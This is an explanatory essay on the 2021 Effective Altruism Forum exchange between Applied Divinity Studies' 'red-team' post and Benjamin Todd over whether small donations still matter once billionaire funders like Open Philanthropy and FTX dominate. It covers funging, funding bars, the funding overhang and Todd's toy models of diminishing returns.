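# Applied Divinity Studies' 2021 argument against the impact of small donations

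## The money in effective altruism in 2021 and how the post came about

The pseudonymous blog Applied Divinity Studies posted "A Red-Team Against the Impact of Small Donations" on the Effective Altruism Forum on 24 November 2021. The essay argued that money given where billionaires already give probably adds little, and that people who want to help would do better to work on the problems themselves or make small, unusual grants. It answered Benjamin Todd's "Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact", posted there the day before. Both posts responded to a rapid change in the finances of effective altruism.

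Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Two of its main causes are global health and animal welfare. Other causes are called longtermist because they focus mainly on the long-run future, which in practice mostly means risks from AI and pandemics. Members also fund work on the movement itself, such as recruiting, which they call "meta" work. In the early years, many members chose well-paid jobs so they could donate much of their income, a practice known as earning to give. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people in the movement, so he had to consider whether earning to give still made sense.

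GiveWell researches charities, mainly in global health, and recommends those it thinks do the most good per dollar. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, directs most of the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. The couple's foundation is Good Ventures. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools donations and makes mostly small longtermist grants, many of them for AI safety. The newest money in 2021 belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues, who had become rich on paper from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In 80,000 Hours' *The growth of effective altruism*, the transcript of a talk from October 2021, Todd recalled meeting Bankman-Fried in 2012 at a student event at MIT. Bankman-Fried heard the case for earning to give at the event, and afterward he "actually went and did it". At the time of the talk, he looked like the strongest example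 yet in favor of earning to give, but FTX collapsed in November 2022.

A funder's *funding bar* is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it will still make a grant. In the October talk, Todd put the bar in global health at roughly the level of the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. He said GiveWell rated the foundation 15 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor households. (His November post uses lower multiples.) A project below the bar may still do plenty of good, but the funder turns it down because it expects to find something better for the same dollar.

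*Funging*, from "fungible", means that one donation displaces another. Suppose a foundation intends to give a charity all of the $100,000 it needs. A small donor, which here means anyone giving from ordinary or high earnings, sends $1,000. The foundation then gives $99,000 and keeps $1,000 for something else. The charity ends up with what it would have had anyway, so the value of the gift depends on what the foundation does with the money it kept. This assumes a limit to what the charity can use well in a given period, called its *room for more funding*. The limit is not sharp, because how steeply returns must fall before the room runs out is a matter of definition, according to the forum's reference entry *Room for more funding*.

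### Todd's estimate of July 2021

In *Is effective altruism growing?*, published by 80,000 Hours in July 2021, Todd estimated that the movement's donors had already committed funds with a present value of $46.1 billion.

| Donors | Billions of dollars | How Todd reached the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 90% of Moskovitz's net worth of $25 billion |
| FTX team | 16.5 | Mostly Bankman-Fried's stake, after a funding round that valued FTX at $18 billion |
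| GiveWell's other donors | 3.3 | $100 million a year, discounted at 4% |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | Possibly "a big underestimate" |
| Founders Pledge (entrepreneurs who pledge part of their proceeds) | 0.8 | 25% of $3.1 billion pledged |
| Giving What We Can (people who pledge part of their income) | 0.5 | $2.3 billion pledged, less 80% for dropouts |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | A guess |
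| Total | 46.1 | "Could easily be off by $10 billion" |

The first two rows make up 85% of the total. The rows where one would look for small donors, GiveWell's other supporters and Giving What We Can, add up to $3.8 billion, or about 8%. One entry values a constant $100 million a year, discounted at 4%, at $3.3 billion when it should be $2.5 billion, but the difference is trivial compared with the errors Todd allowed for.

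He called the figures "extremely rough", said that he had produced most of them off the top of his head, and asked readers to treat the article like notes from a podcast. By October he was saying that they could be off by a factor of five in either direction, a far wider margin than $10 billion. The weakest entry was FTX. He said it could easily lose 80% of its value in a market crash or to a competitor, and that its founders could not sell a large part of their holdings without driving down the price. A year later, Roman Ugarte rechecked the sum in *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet*. He thought the total was "in the ballpark" but changed some of the entries.

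Todd put the 2015 total at about $10 billion, so the total had grown more than fourfold, with much of the growth in 2020 and 2021. Spending had grown more slowly, from perhaps $160 million a year to $420 million. Open Philanthropy accounted for about 60% of the $420 million, GiveWell's other donors for 20% and everyone else for 20%. Todd described this spending as just over 1% of the committed capital, but it is 0.9% of $46.1 billion. The spending figure dates from early 2020 and relies on Open Philanthropy's average grants for 2017 to 2019, while the capital figure includes the FTX valuation of July 2021, so the comparison makes giving look somewhat slower than it was. Even so, 1% was low by the movement's own standards. When participants in a 2020 meeting of its leaders were asked how much of the capital donors should give away each year, their median answer was 3%.

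The number of people in the movement was harder to estimate. The research group Rethink Priorities had used the movement's 2019 survey to estimate that it had 6,500 active members, with a plausible range of 4,700 to 10,000. Todd added about 14% for a year's growth to reach 7,400. About 2,600 of these were "committed" in a stricter sense.

### The overhang, worked through

Todd's name for the gap between the two trends was a *funding overhang*: more money committed to a set of causes than the available people and projects can use well at present. He illustrated it with what he called "semi-made-up numbers". The sum compares the income that the capital could yield for ever with the cost of employing the members who want to work in the movement:

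overhang = (capital × 2%) − (members × 30% × $100,000)

The 2% is a cautious rate at which an investor can draw on a portfolio each year without shrinking it. The 30% is the share of members whom EA donors would employ, at a cost of $100,000 each per year. For 2015, Todd assumed $10 billion and 2,500 people. The capital would yield $200 million a year and 750 salaries would cost $75 million, leaving $125 million. For 2021, he assumed $50 billion and 7,500 people. The yield would be $1 billion and 2,250 salaries would cost $225 million, leaving $775 million. Between the two years, the capital grew fivefold, the number of people threefold, and the annual surplus about sixfold.

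The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumptions. Todd noted in a footnote that a community planning to spend its capital over 30 years could draw 3 or 4% a year; at 4%, the surplus for 2021 rises to $1,775 million. But if each of those 2,250 employees needed about $444,000 a year, including equipment and outside contractors, the original surplus would disappear. The formula also counts only staff, leaving out bed nets, vaccines and cash transfers, which donors can fund in quantity without hiring effective altruists. Todd therefore limited his claim to longtermist and meta work, where projects need people who share the movement's outlook. He thought an overhang was "less obvious" in global health and, to a lesser extent, in animal welfare. He did not regard the surplus as wasted, since donors could invest it or pay people outside the movement.

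He also tried a second method, estimating the value of members' future work. If a member's work is worth $50,000 to $500,000 a year and 20 years of it remain, 7,400 members are worth between $7.4 billion and $74 billion, with a central guess of $20 billion. Effective altruism had almost $50 billion in funds, so by the central guess its funds would be worth more than its people, whereas in an ordinary economy human capital usually outweighs physical capital. But the comparison is inconclusive because the estimate for people spans a tenfold range.

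Readers took away the advice on careers. Todd wrote that an additional donor would typically have to give over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million, for him to consider them as valuable as an additional well-suited grantmaker, research leader or founder. For junior and supporting roles, he put the equivalent at $400,000 to $4 million. He still saw some value in earning to give, especially in global health, but someone who gave $5,000 a year might understandably have felt superfluous.

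Todd came to regret the term "overhang". In the October talk for 80,000 Hours, he said that using it "makes it sound like it's easy to get funding", which it was not. There was a lot of money available, but projects had to meet a high standard to get it.

### The blog and its earlier argument about growth

Todd's July article for 80,000 Hours included a chart from Applied Divinity Studies showing Open Philanthropy's grants by year. The blog covered technology culture, effective altruism and "progress studies", a loose field concerned with why societies advance. Its 2021 piece *The moral foundations of progress* considers whether perpetual economic growth is compatible with a plurality of moral values. In The Browser's *Browser Interviews*, the blog's author described trying to come up with interesting ideas without worrying too much about whether they are the correct view, while trying very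 hard to avoid being badly wrong, an approach that suits a red team rather well. The interview also includes the remark that effective altruists believe by default in the efficient markets hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect what people know, so bargains are rare. The November essay starts from a similar idea about charity.

The chart came out of a dispute in March 2021. In *Why Hasn't Effective Altruism Grown Since 2015?*, Applied Divinity Studies (2021) had compiled Open Philanthropy's grants from its public database and found that they peaked in 2017 and then plateaued. The money GiveWell directed to charities had levelled off after 2015, and Google searches for "effective altruism" were at about their 2015 level. Applied Divinity Studies offered several explanations, including that the movement had already reached most of the people its ideas would ever attract.

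The three charts were weaker evidence than they appeared. Katja Grace (2021), in *Why does Applied Divinity Studies think EA hasn't grown*, noticed that the two money charts both reflected the fact that Open Philanthropy had not scaled up its giving. GiveWell's money from other sources had grown. Open Philanthropy wrote to the blog to warn against reading much into single years, because its database records the full amount of a multi-year grant under the date of the first payment. Two days after the first post, the author conceded a good deal in *Responses and Testimonies on EA Growth*, writing that effective altruism was stagnating in some ways but not in others, and that Good Ventures was deliberately holding back while GiveWell and Open Philanthropy built up their staff.

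Todd's July article links to the March post and addresses the same question with a different measure. The blog had looked mostly at flows, the money going out and the interest coming in each year. Todd looked at the stock of committed money and people, which was growing fast. So the flat line on the borrowed chart meant that wealth was accumulating faster than anyone was spending it.

The March follow-up also contains an early form of the November essay's argument. It relays a short history from Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. Good Ventures began giving on a large scale around 2014, and each year it gave about as much as the roughly $222 million that Giving What We Can had recorded from all its members in its whole existence. After that, the author wrote, earning to give was "much less compelling".

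### Two days in November

By the autumn, Todd had come across several people who were no longer sure their donations would do any good, because large donors seemed to be taking all the opportunities. On 23 November he posted his reply, arguing that small donations still had a significant effect.

The comments show that the doubt had spread. The head of one small organisation thanked him, because the idea that "EA has loads of money" had led prospective donors to assume someone else had already paid, which made it harder to raise funds. Another reader suspected that people were asking both whether donating worked and whether others in the movement would still respect them for it. This reader thought the answer to the second question had drifted from "yeah, definitely" towards "not really". A third did not understand why Open Philanthropy didn't fill every funding gap at GiveWell's top charities,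 and thought Todd's post read like a justification after the fact.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and researcher who wrote often on the forum, objected that the post was "kind of too 'feel good'". He wanted to see "a more angsty post" about the likelihood that most of the movement's impact would not come from individual donors, and about what followed from that. He suggested that perhaps members should try to influence how the billions were spent, although Open Philanthropy did not seem very approachable. Or perhaps the habits of the early movement suited a world without billionaires, and seeking prestige outside effective altruism was now better than earning to give. Todd replied that this post addressed one specific misunderstanding and that he had dealt with the wider implications in his July article and his October talk, though he admitted that those "weren't angsty either".

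Applied Divinity Studies took up the request less than 29 hours after Todd's post went online. The author quoted Sempere's comment at the top of the essay and volunteered as "naturally an angsty person" with little reputation to lose. In military planning and computer security, a red team is a group that attacks its own side's plans to find the weak points before an enemy does. Here it meant making the best case against a conclusion that most forum readers, quite possibly including the author, would have liked to be true.

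The essay was meant to counterbalance Todd's, and the author was open about selecting arguments for that purpose. The author took the arguments seriously but wrote, "I don't see them as definitive", and wanted readers to start with Todd's essay. The author also expected Todd to agree with most of the practical advice, and left readers to decide whether this made the advice robust or the author "really bad at red-teaming".

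## Why Applied Divinity Studies thought small donations add little

The essay opens with its conclusion that, instead of earning to give, people should take on more ambitious, risky and entrepreneurial work, and make "weirder and more speculative small donations" with whatever they still give away. Its case against small donations was therefore narrower than the title suggests, applying only to modest gifts to an organisation that Open Philanthropy or GiveWell already supports, or would support if it were good enough. Todd had corrected some popular myths about such gifts, but the author pointed out that bad arguments against a view do not make the view right.

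### Large funders have probably filled the gaps

Todd had said he would give to the LTFF ahead of a global health fund. He expected it to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective, mainly because AI safety and catastrophic pandemics are bigger problems that receive less attention. The author agreed that the public neglects these problems but denied that effective altruists do. A donor needs to know how far the next dollar will go, and even in a hugely important field it may not go far if others have already paid for the good work. So a longtermist donor would have to show three things:

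1. Some longtermist organisations are short of money.
2. With more money, they could do more or better work.
3. The existing large funders in effective altruism cannot supply it.

Todd had not argued for these in much detail, and Applied Divinity Studies was not sure that any of them held. Without strong evidence, it assumed by default that someone would fund any excellent organisation that shared the movement's outlook.

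Todd's example of a project that could absorb billions was CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which was raising $3.5 billion to develop vaccines against the next pandemic. Applied Divinity Studies thought it looked great at face value, and asked why Open Philanthropy didn't just fund it. The same question applies to any cause. Why should a donor who has done far less research think a project is a good idea if Open Philanthropy does not fund it, and why add more money if it does?

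The author anticipated the objection that this defers too much to Open Philanthropy, whose staff have limited time and who don't include most of the world's clever people. The author replied that business rivals keep their insights to themselves, but a member of the movement who spots a good opportunity has every reason to tell Open Philanthropy. The author would post such an insight on the forum and ask for criticism before giving any money. If Open Philanthropy was still evaluating CEPI, small donations in the meantime would only bring the work forward by the length of the evaluation. And if professionals needed that long to decide, the author argued, a donor should not expect to settle the question with five minutes of thought.

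This depends on good ideas reaching Open Philanthropy. One commenter guessed that if a genius outside effective altruism had a valuable idea, the chance that effective altruists would recognise it as effective was less than half. The objection holds even if that number is wrong, as long as some good ideas never get through.

Another commenter proposed Rethink Priorities, a research group, as an organisation that met all three conditions. It wanted to raise about $5.4 million by the end of 2022 and believed it could use up to $12.9 million effectively. Depending on how much it raised, it planned to spend roughly 26% to 41% of the additional money on longtermist work. Its director of development said that major grantmakers had several times given it only 25% to 50% of what it asked for. That is decent evidence that the group was short of money, but weaker evidence on the other two conditions,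 because the group itself was judging how well it could use more, and large funders that had given half could presumably have given the rest. The commenter also admitted that such an opportunity can disappear as soon as one major grantmaker changes its mind.

A third commenter thought the usual view in AI safety was that the well-vetted groups had enough money and the others might do more harm than good, so funders were waiting for more good groups to develop. A graduate student had told this commenter that the top four computer science departments were not short of money, but that those ranked tenth to twentieth were somewhat short. This is hearsay, but it suggests that the gaps were in places large funders knew less well.

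The author conceded one large exception to the argument, GiveDirectly, but considered it five to ten times less effective than GiveWell's top charities. The author still asked why a donor shouldn't count on GiveWell to fill the Against Malaria Foundation's funding gap.

### Alice, Bob and the 50% question

A donor could avoid guessing by asking Open Philanthropy whether it intends to fill a charity's budget, and asking the charity whether it needs money. Applied Divinity Studies doubted that the answers would be candid, because of a problem Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later led Open Philanthropy, had described in GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (December 2014).

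Suppose a charity can use another $100,000, and Alice and Bob are each willing to give all of it. If either learns that the other plans to give, the best choice is to keep their own money for another charity. Both therefore have a reason to hide their plans and wait for the other to give.

The author compared large foundations to Bob and small donors to Alice, and concluded that if GiveWell wants small donors to keep giving, "they have to hide their plans". GiveWell might want this so that it can save money for other causes or, more creditably, so that charities do not come to depend on a single donor. In a footnote, the author wondered whether spreading this argument was harmful, but decided it was better to put it where people could refute it than to leave some readers privately convinced that donations were useless.

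But GiveWell had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the story. Its ideal was for Alice and Bob to be honest with each other and give $50,000 each. In practice, Good Ventures announced its grants before the December giving season. It could have waited to see what individuals gave and then topped each charity up to its target, but that would have made individuals' choices between charities almost meaningless.

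In a harder case, a donor told GiveWell they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should receive at most $6.3 million, while the donor preferred $8.3 million. If GiveWell fully offset the gift by recommending that others give less to SCI, the charity would end up with $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have received $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target at $6.8 million, halfway between those two outcomes, so that donors would not regret sharing their plans.

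In 2014, at least, GiveWell disclosed its plans and published its reasoning. A weaker form of the author's worry still applies. GiveWell acknowledged that a gift this year might lead Good Ventures to give the same charity less next year, though it considered the link very indirect. *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) develops this point. Suppose a foundation pays half of whatever gap it finds each year, and any unfilled part carries over. A $1 donation adds a full dollar this year but shrinks next year's gap by $1, which reduces the foundation's next grant by 50 cents.

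The author's other evidence was a sentence by Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser. In *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking*, Muehlhauser (2017) wrote that the foundation typically avoided providing more than 50% of an organisation's funding, because an organisation that depended too much on one source would be fragile. The author saw a hopeful reading and a bleak one. On the hopeful reading, small donors get a one-to-one match, because every $100 they give lets the foundation give another $100 without exceeding the 50% limit. On the bleak reading, a charity can use only so much money, and the foundation will provide whatever small donors don't. A gift for bed nets then buys no extra nets and is in effect "a donation to Dustin Moskovitz".

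Both readings can follow from one rule. Suppose a charity has room for an amount C, other donors give D, and the foundation matches them without exceeding the charity's room. The foundation gives the smaller of D and C − D, so the charity receives the smaller of 2D and C. If the charity has room for $1 million and other donors give $300,000, it receives $600,000, and another $100 from a small donor raises that total by $200. If other donors give $600,000, the foundation adds the last $400,000, and another $100 reduces the foundation's grant by $100, leaving the total unchanged. The foundation therefore matches additional donations only until other donors have supplied half of what the charity can use. Muehlhauser saw that such a policy would encourage donors to time their gifts strategically. Some might wait for the foundation to give first so that the gap looks larger, while others might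 give before it does so that it has more to match.

Open Philanthropy had no such rule. Three months before the essay, Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours in an interview that the 50% figure had always been "a nervousness thing" (Wiblin and Harris 2021, *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*), and a commenter quoted the relevant part under the essay. Open Philanthropy provided more than half of the funding of many effective altruist organisations, and sometimes 95%. Karnofsky thought other people's donations had some multiplying effect, but not one-to-one. Sometimes the foundation estimated how much longtermist money might support an organisation and paid its own proportion, which had often come to about two thirds. A funder that sets its share this way gives the same amount whatever a particular small donor does, so an extra $1 from that donor adds roughly $1. An earlier critique,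 *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, put a fair share for Good Ventures at more than 80%, given how much larger it was than GiveWell's other donors.

More recent statements give the hopeful reading some support. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says that many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source, so $1 from someone else can unlock about $1 from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy had also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches, but the donors it invited to ask about these were those giving over $250,000 a year to AI safety.

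Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, the foundation has also confirmed on the forum that it often caps its share of an organisation's budget to encourage the organisation to find other donors. It assesses the organisation on its full projected budget, so a partial grant does not mean that it thinks the next dollar would do little. This gives other donors a reason to add to what the foundation gives. The cap is 20% for GiveWell's own running costs, according to a page GiveWell updated in December 2025. But many grantees still rely on one funder. Jack Lewars (2026) wrote in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that often nobody could take over as majority funder if the main one left.

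Alice and Bob's problem came up again in July 2026, when Coefficient Giving gave GiveWell $1 billion. In the discussion *$1 billion grant to GiveWell*, one commenter suggested that GiveWell's other donors were now free to support different charities for a year. Another objected that this assumes the amount GiveWell can grant is fixed, when more money might lead it to grant more. The bleak reading makes the same assumption.

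### Where the displaced money goes

Todd was not very worried about funging among longtermist charities, because Open Philanthropy could grant the money it saved to other charities in the same field. Applied Divinity Studies replied that this depends on how Open Philanthropy decides how much to spend, and considered three possibilities.

| How Open Philanthropy might spend | What happens to a displaced $1,000 | The author's view |
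|---|---|---|
| **Fixed budget:** it funds the best projects up to a set sum each year | It goes to the next project on the list | The gift does good, but Open Philanthropy does not work this way |
| **Fixed bar:** it funds everything above a set level of cost-effectiveness | It stays unspent, since everything above the bar already has money | The gift frees nothing useful |
| **Limited time:** it funds every excellent project it has time to evaluate | It stays unspent, since the staff can evaluate no more projects than before | The gift frees nothing useful, and this is the most plausible account |

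Applied Divinity Studies rejected the idea of a fixed budget because of Todd's figures. If donors had committed about $46 billion and were giving away only about 1% a year, a shortage of money could hardly be holding them back. Todd had also written that research and grantmaking capacity had not caught up with the funds. In the August interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said something similar about longtermism. He thought it still lacked clarity about what it was trying to do, which made it hard to "push out money" on the scale he hoped for later.

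Applied Divinity Studies therefore concluded that donors might be justified in supporting something Open Philanthropy had not noticed, but not in adding to something it already supported. A lack of research could explain why a funder had missed a charity, but not why GiveWell would give too little to the Against Malaria Foundation, which it knew well.

Another explanation is that the funder is saving the money for later. In an earlier year, GiveWell explained that researchers had investigated its top charities about as thoroughly as they could, and that Good Ventures could have given the charities anything from nothing to more than $100 million. It was hard to decide when a grant was better than keeping the money for a future opportunity. If a foundation is holding back for that reason, the $1,000 that a small donor saves it is spent later and may still do a lot of good.

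One commenter raised this point, describing such a gift as patient philanthropy with Open Philanthropy as the intermediary. The author called it a good point but doubted that the money would necessarily be given away. Moskovitz seemed sincere, the author said, but other billionaires did not appear to be on track to keep their generous pledges, and a foundation's values may drift over a century. The donor would be giving Moskovitz money and trusting him to "do the right thing with it eventually". The commenter replied that the money would be going to Open Philanthropy, unless Moskovitz adjusted his contributions each year to match its spending.

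In the same reply, the author conceded that if the clever, unusual people a donor knows would do only 1% as much good per dollar as the Against Malaria Foundation, supporting the foundation is probably still better, even accounting for displacement. GiveDirectly was about 10% as good as GiveWell's top charities, and the author thought it "a somewhat hard sell" that the essay's arguments added up to a tenfold loss. By this rough estimate, an ordinary gift to a top charity probably keeps more than a tenth of its apparent value, a good deal more than the essay's bleakest passages imply.

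The bar was also less fixed than the author supposed. Todd replied that funders lower their bars as more money arrives, and after the $1 billion gift of July 2026 both Coefficient Giving and GiveWell had lowered theirs, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*.

### What the author would fund

The advice is based on what large foundations find hard to do. Applied Divinity Studies quoted Scott Alexander's summary that small donors could still help with things it would be "too weird and awkward" to ask Moskovitz and Tuna to pay for. To protect its reputation, a foundation might avoid a project with a 90% chance of going well and a 10% chance of going very badly, or one that could later attract accusations of racism, such as a sperm bank for Nobel laureates. The economist Tyler Cowen also observed, when he launched his grant programme Emergent Ventures, that the fixed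 cost of processing a request counts against very small proposals. Considering a $500 grant would take more staff time than it was worth to Open Philanthropy, but a friend of the applicant can decide over lunch.

The author therefore made three recommendations about money. Donors should fund individuals whose work they expect to matter, especially when they know things about the person that an institution could not easily check. They should fund weird projects that still look cost-effective, and treat it as a good sign if they would be embarrassed for their parents or employer to find out. They should also consider funding themselves, by saving enough to retire early and then doing work that no foundation would pay for.

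The author also advised people to think bigger in their own work. When the movement was poor, a $1 million project returning ten times its cost looked better than a $1 billion project returning five times. With billions available, the larger project is better because it produces $5 billion of benefit rather than $10 million. For the same reason, the author thought starting an organisation had become more valuable relative to improving an existing one.

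The advice about weird grants met the most resistance. A grantmaker at EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, knew of no application it had rejected for being weird. The grantmaker said EA Funds was keen on weird ideas that made sense and could easily refer them to private donors, at least for longtermist and meta projects. It had received few or no weird proposals in other areas.

The author replied that every group finds something weird, and that "things that might create PR risk for OpenPhil" would have been a better description. The example was charter cities, which are new cities with their own laws, typically financed in poor countries by investors from rich ones. Rethink Priorities had warned that these could attract accusations of neocolonialism, justified or not. The grantmaker didn't think EA Funds would worry about this, and said its fund managers just hadn't been very excited about charter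 cities. If so, the example shows a disagreement about merit more than a fear of bad publicity. Someone else said an idea might make sense to an applicant but not to a fund manager. The grantmaker answered that individual donors have the same limitation, and that adding more of them would probably just lower the standard.

Better support came from a donor who had funded, or encouraged others to fund, projects that grantmakers had passed over. The grantmakers had usually done so because they had once had a bad experience with the applicants, knew nobody who could vouch for them, or felt uneasy for some other reason, not because they objected to the idea. This donor knew and trusted the people, so could fund work that nobody else would, but did not think the method would scale indefinitely. This is one person's account of their own grants, without results, but it identifies an advantage that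 a small donor can have over a foundation with a large research staff.

It also helps with a tension in the essay. The author argued at the start that anyone with a good idea should post it on the forum, because Open Philanthropy would hear of it there. That works for facts about a vaccine programme, but much less well for a private judgement that a friend is honest and unusually capable. Another commenter worried that readers would miss this distinction. People had formed the movement partly to share the work of finding out which projects are effective, the commenter wrote, and a donor looking for weird projects alone would struggle to do better than anyone else. A bad reputation also sometimes reflects a bad idea.

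The author's last and least conventional idea was "high-variance angel philanthropy". The name suggests backing people early, as angel investors do, and accepting that most of the bets may fail. The author considered the idea tricky and left it for another post, which does not seem to have appeared.

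## Why Benjamin Todd thought small donations still count, and where the two part

Applied Divinity Studies took the nearly $50 billion in available funding as a sign that the best projects probably had the money they needed. Todd thought a donor could learn very little from that total, because even a patient foundation would give away only a few percent of its endowment each year and so would always have billions in reserve. He made this case in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact*, and later more fully in a long comment under the red-team.

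### What the next dollar does

The case for giving $1,000 depends on *marginal cost-effectiveness*, the good done by the next dollar rather than the average dollar. New money tends to lower it because funders take the best opportunities first. How far it falls depends on how fast people find new opportunities.

Todd had cost-effectiveness estimates for global health. Open Philanthropy believed that GiveWell's marginal grants had recently been about 10 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly's cash transfers, and expected this to fall to 7 to 8 times. GiveWell was aiming for 8 times or better with most of its money and expected about a fifth to go to projects at 5 to 8 times. A fall from 10 to 7 times would reduce the good done per dollar by 30%. By the same estimates, $4,250 given at 8 times the value of cash did as much good as saving the life of a child under five. If the cost rises in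 proportion as cost-effectiveness falls, the same good would have cost about $3,400 at 10 times and would cost about $4,860 at 7 times.

Todd expected the value of additional donations to decline gradually, since there should be many more projects with 5 times the value of cash transfers than with 10 times. Once those projects were funded, donors could still give cash to very poor households. Lifting everyone out of extreme poverty would cost perhaps $100 billion a year, far more than the movement could pay, and he thought a dollar sent to these households still produced about 100 times as much wellbeing as a dollar the donor spent at home.

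Longtermism had no such benchmark. Todd suggested looking through the LTFF's recent grants, and said the worst of them "look pretty good to me". He believed the bar had dropped a little, because funders now paid for things like PhD programmes, which he considered somewhat less effective than supporting core organisations. He also thought returns fell faster in longtermism than in global health. These are one well-informed person's impressions, so his preference for the LTFF rests mostly on how large and neglected he thought its problems were, which is the step the red-team had questioned.

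Todd's main example was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, to which Open Philanthropy had just given $11 million. If a small donor adds $1,000 and Open Philanthropy doesn't react, CHAI has $1,000 more, which should do about as much good as the last $1,000 of Open Philanthropy's grant. If Open Philanthropy instead gives CHAI $1,000 less in the next round, it has $1,000 to grant elsewhere in its longtermist budget. Todd expected some mixture of the two. Either way, the donor would do about as much good per dollar as the last dollars Open Philanthropy granted, and would only have to look through its grants database.

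Carl Shulman, a researcher who also advised Open Philanthropy, had argued much the same in the 2016 giving season, in *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*. A donor who trusts a foundation's judgement can give to one of its grantees, then email the foundation and ask it to cut its own grant by the same amount. In his view, a donor might ask for this displacement because it guarantees that each dollar they give is worth as much as the foundation's last dollar. A donor who wants to do better can enter a donor lottery, in which $1,000 buys a 1 in 100 chance of deciding where $100,000 goes. The winner then has enough money to justify serious research.

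A commenter on Shulman's post pointed out that even if a small donor does as well as a foundation does with its last dollar, both may do much worse than a small donor did a few years earlier. That matters to anyone choosing between donating and something else, such as a different career. Shulman thought the advantage of donors who reached neglected areas early had declined somewhat but not collapsed.

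### Todd's toy model

To show how far the value of a dollar might fall, Todd imagined longtermist donors funding work on a problem such as AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The donors fund the best work first, so the return falls from 1,000 units of value per dollar on the first $1 billion to 100 on the next $10 billion and 10 on the next $100 billion.

| Tranche | Units per dollar | Value if donors have $10 billion | Value if donors have $20 billion |
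|---|---|---|---|
| First $1 billion | 1,000 | 1,000 billion | 1,000 billion |
| Next $10 billion | 100 | 900 billion (from $9 billion) | 1,000 billion |
| Next $100 billion | 10 | None | 90 billion (from $9 billion) |
| Total | | 1,900 billion, or 190 per dollar | 2,090 billion, or 104.5 per dollar |

Donors with $10 billion have used up the first tranche and $9 billion of the second. If small donors give another $1 million, it also goes into the second tranche, where it returns 100:1. That is below the large donors' average of 190:1 but equal to the return on their last million. If a second billionaire gives $10 billion instead, $1 billion of it finishes the second tranche and $9 billion goes into the third. This second $10 billion adds 190 billion units, an average of 19:1, which Todd still considered worth doing.

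In the table, a small donor who arrives after the second billionaire earns only 10:1, a tenth of what the same gift would have earned before, which supports the red-team's argument. Most of that drop comes from the table's steps. Todd said that the real curve was smooth and roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the total adds the same amount of value and halves the value of the next dollar. But the movement's funds had grown 4.6-fold since 2015, which on that curve would cut the value of the next dollar by nearly four fifths if the supply of projects had stayed the same. GiveWell's margin was falling much less. Researchers may have been finding new projects quickly, or most of the new money may not have reached any charity yet.

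Todd thought that both were happening. In his model, a foundation with $10 billion to spend over ten years gives about $1 billion a year. If small donors have another $1 billion between them, the best combined plan is to give $1.1 billion a year. The small donors can add $100 million each year, or they can give all their money in the first year, in which case the foundation gives $100 million that year and $1.1 billion in each of the other nine. In the second case the foundation cuts its first-year giving by 90%, but the charities receive the same total on the same schedule either way.

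Todd gave the same answer to the three accounts of how Open Philanthropy might decide what to spend. He thought the fixed-bar account came closest, but that the bar moves. A funder that means to give away most of its fortune sets its bar by the value it expects from the last dollar it will give. When others contribute more, that last dollar buys something slightly worse, so the funder lowers the bar and spends the money it saved, though this may take several years. CEPI, the vaccine programme, had no grant because Open Philanthropy expected to find projects 10 to 100 times better, but a project below the current bar can still be well worth a donor's money.

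The argument depends on the large funder's intentions. Todd expected Moskovitz to give away almost all his money even if nothing better than GiveDirectly remained. If so, Moskovitz's bar for funding could fall a long way before he stopped giving.

### Smooth returns or a cliff

A commenter on Todd's post was more pessimistic about both halves of the CHAI example. Suppose a research organisation spends nearly all its money on salaries and has already hired everyone it considers worth hiring, given how many people its managers can supervise. Another 1% on its budget may pay for a much weaker researcher, or it may sit in the bank until it replaces a later donation. An estimate of a charity's room for more funding may mark the point where extra money becomes much less useful. If Open Philanthropy had deliberately filled the whole gap, or slightly overfilled it, matching the value of its last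 dollar would mean doing little good.

Todd replied that there were "no sharp cut offs", and that an organisation can almost always find some use for 1% more money. He also argued that a donor should consider the whole community, which was giving roughly $400 million a year. Another $1,000 would do about as much good as the $1,000 before it. The commenter accepted this for global health but expected the value of extra donations to fall much faster where the money mostly paid researchers. In AI safety, funders might already be supporting everyone who would do more good than harm.

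The commenter has the stronger argument about a single organisation, because a few dollars can buy another bed net but can't hire another researcher. Todd's appeal to the whole community also requires a way for money to move from an organisation that has enough to one that can use more. The obvious way is displacement, in which Open Philanthropy sees that CHAI has enough and gives its own money to another organisation. So the faster returns diminish at a single charity, the more Todd's case depends on the large funder spending what it saves.

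### Whether the displaced money gets spent in time

The community was giving away 1% of its capital each year, and the two sides drew opposite conclusions from this. The pessimistic commenter thought that a foundation that wanted to spend everything within its founders' lifetimes would give so little only if it could not find enough good projects, so another $1,000 would not help it. Todd blamed the low rate on the slow growth of grantmaking and research. He thought something like 5% would be better and expected Open Philanthropy to increase its giving several times over within a decade. GiveWell expected to be able to spend down its own reserves sooner, in 2023.

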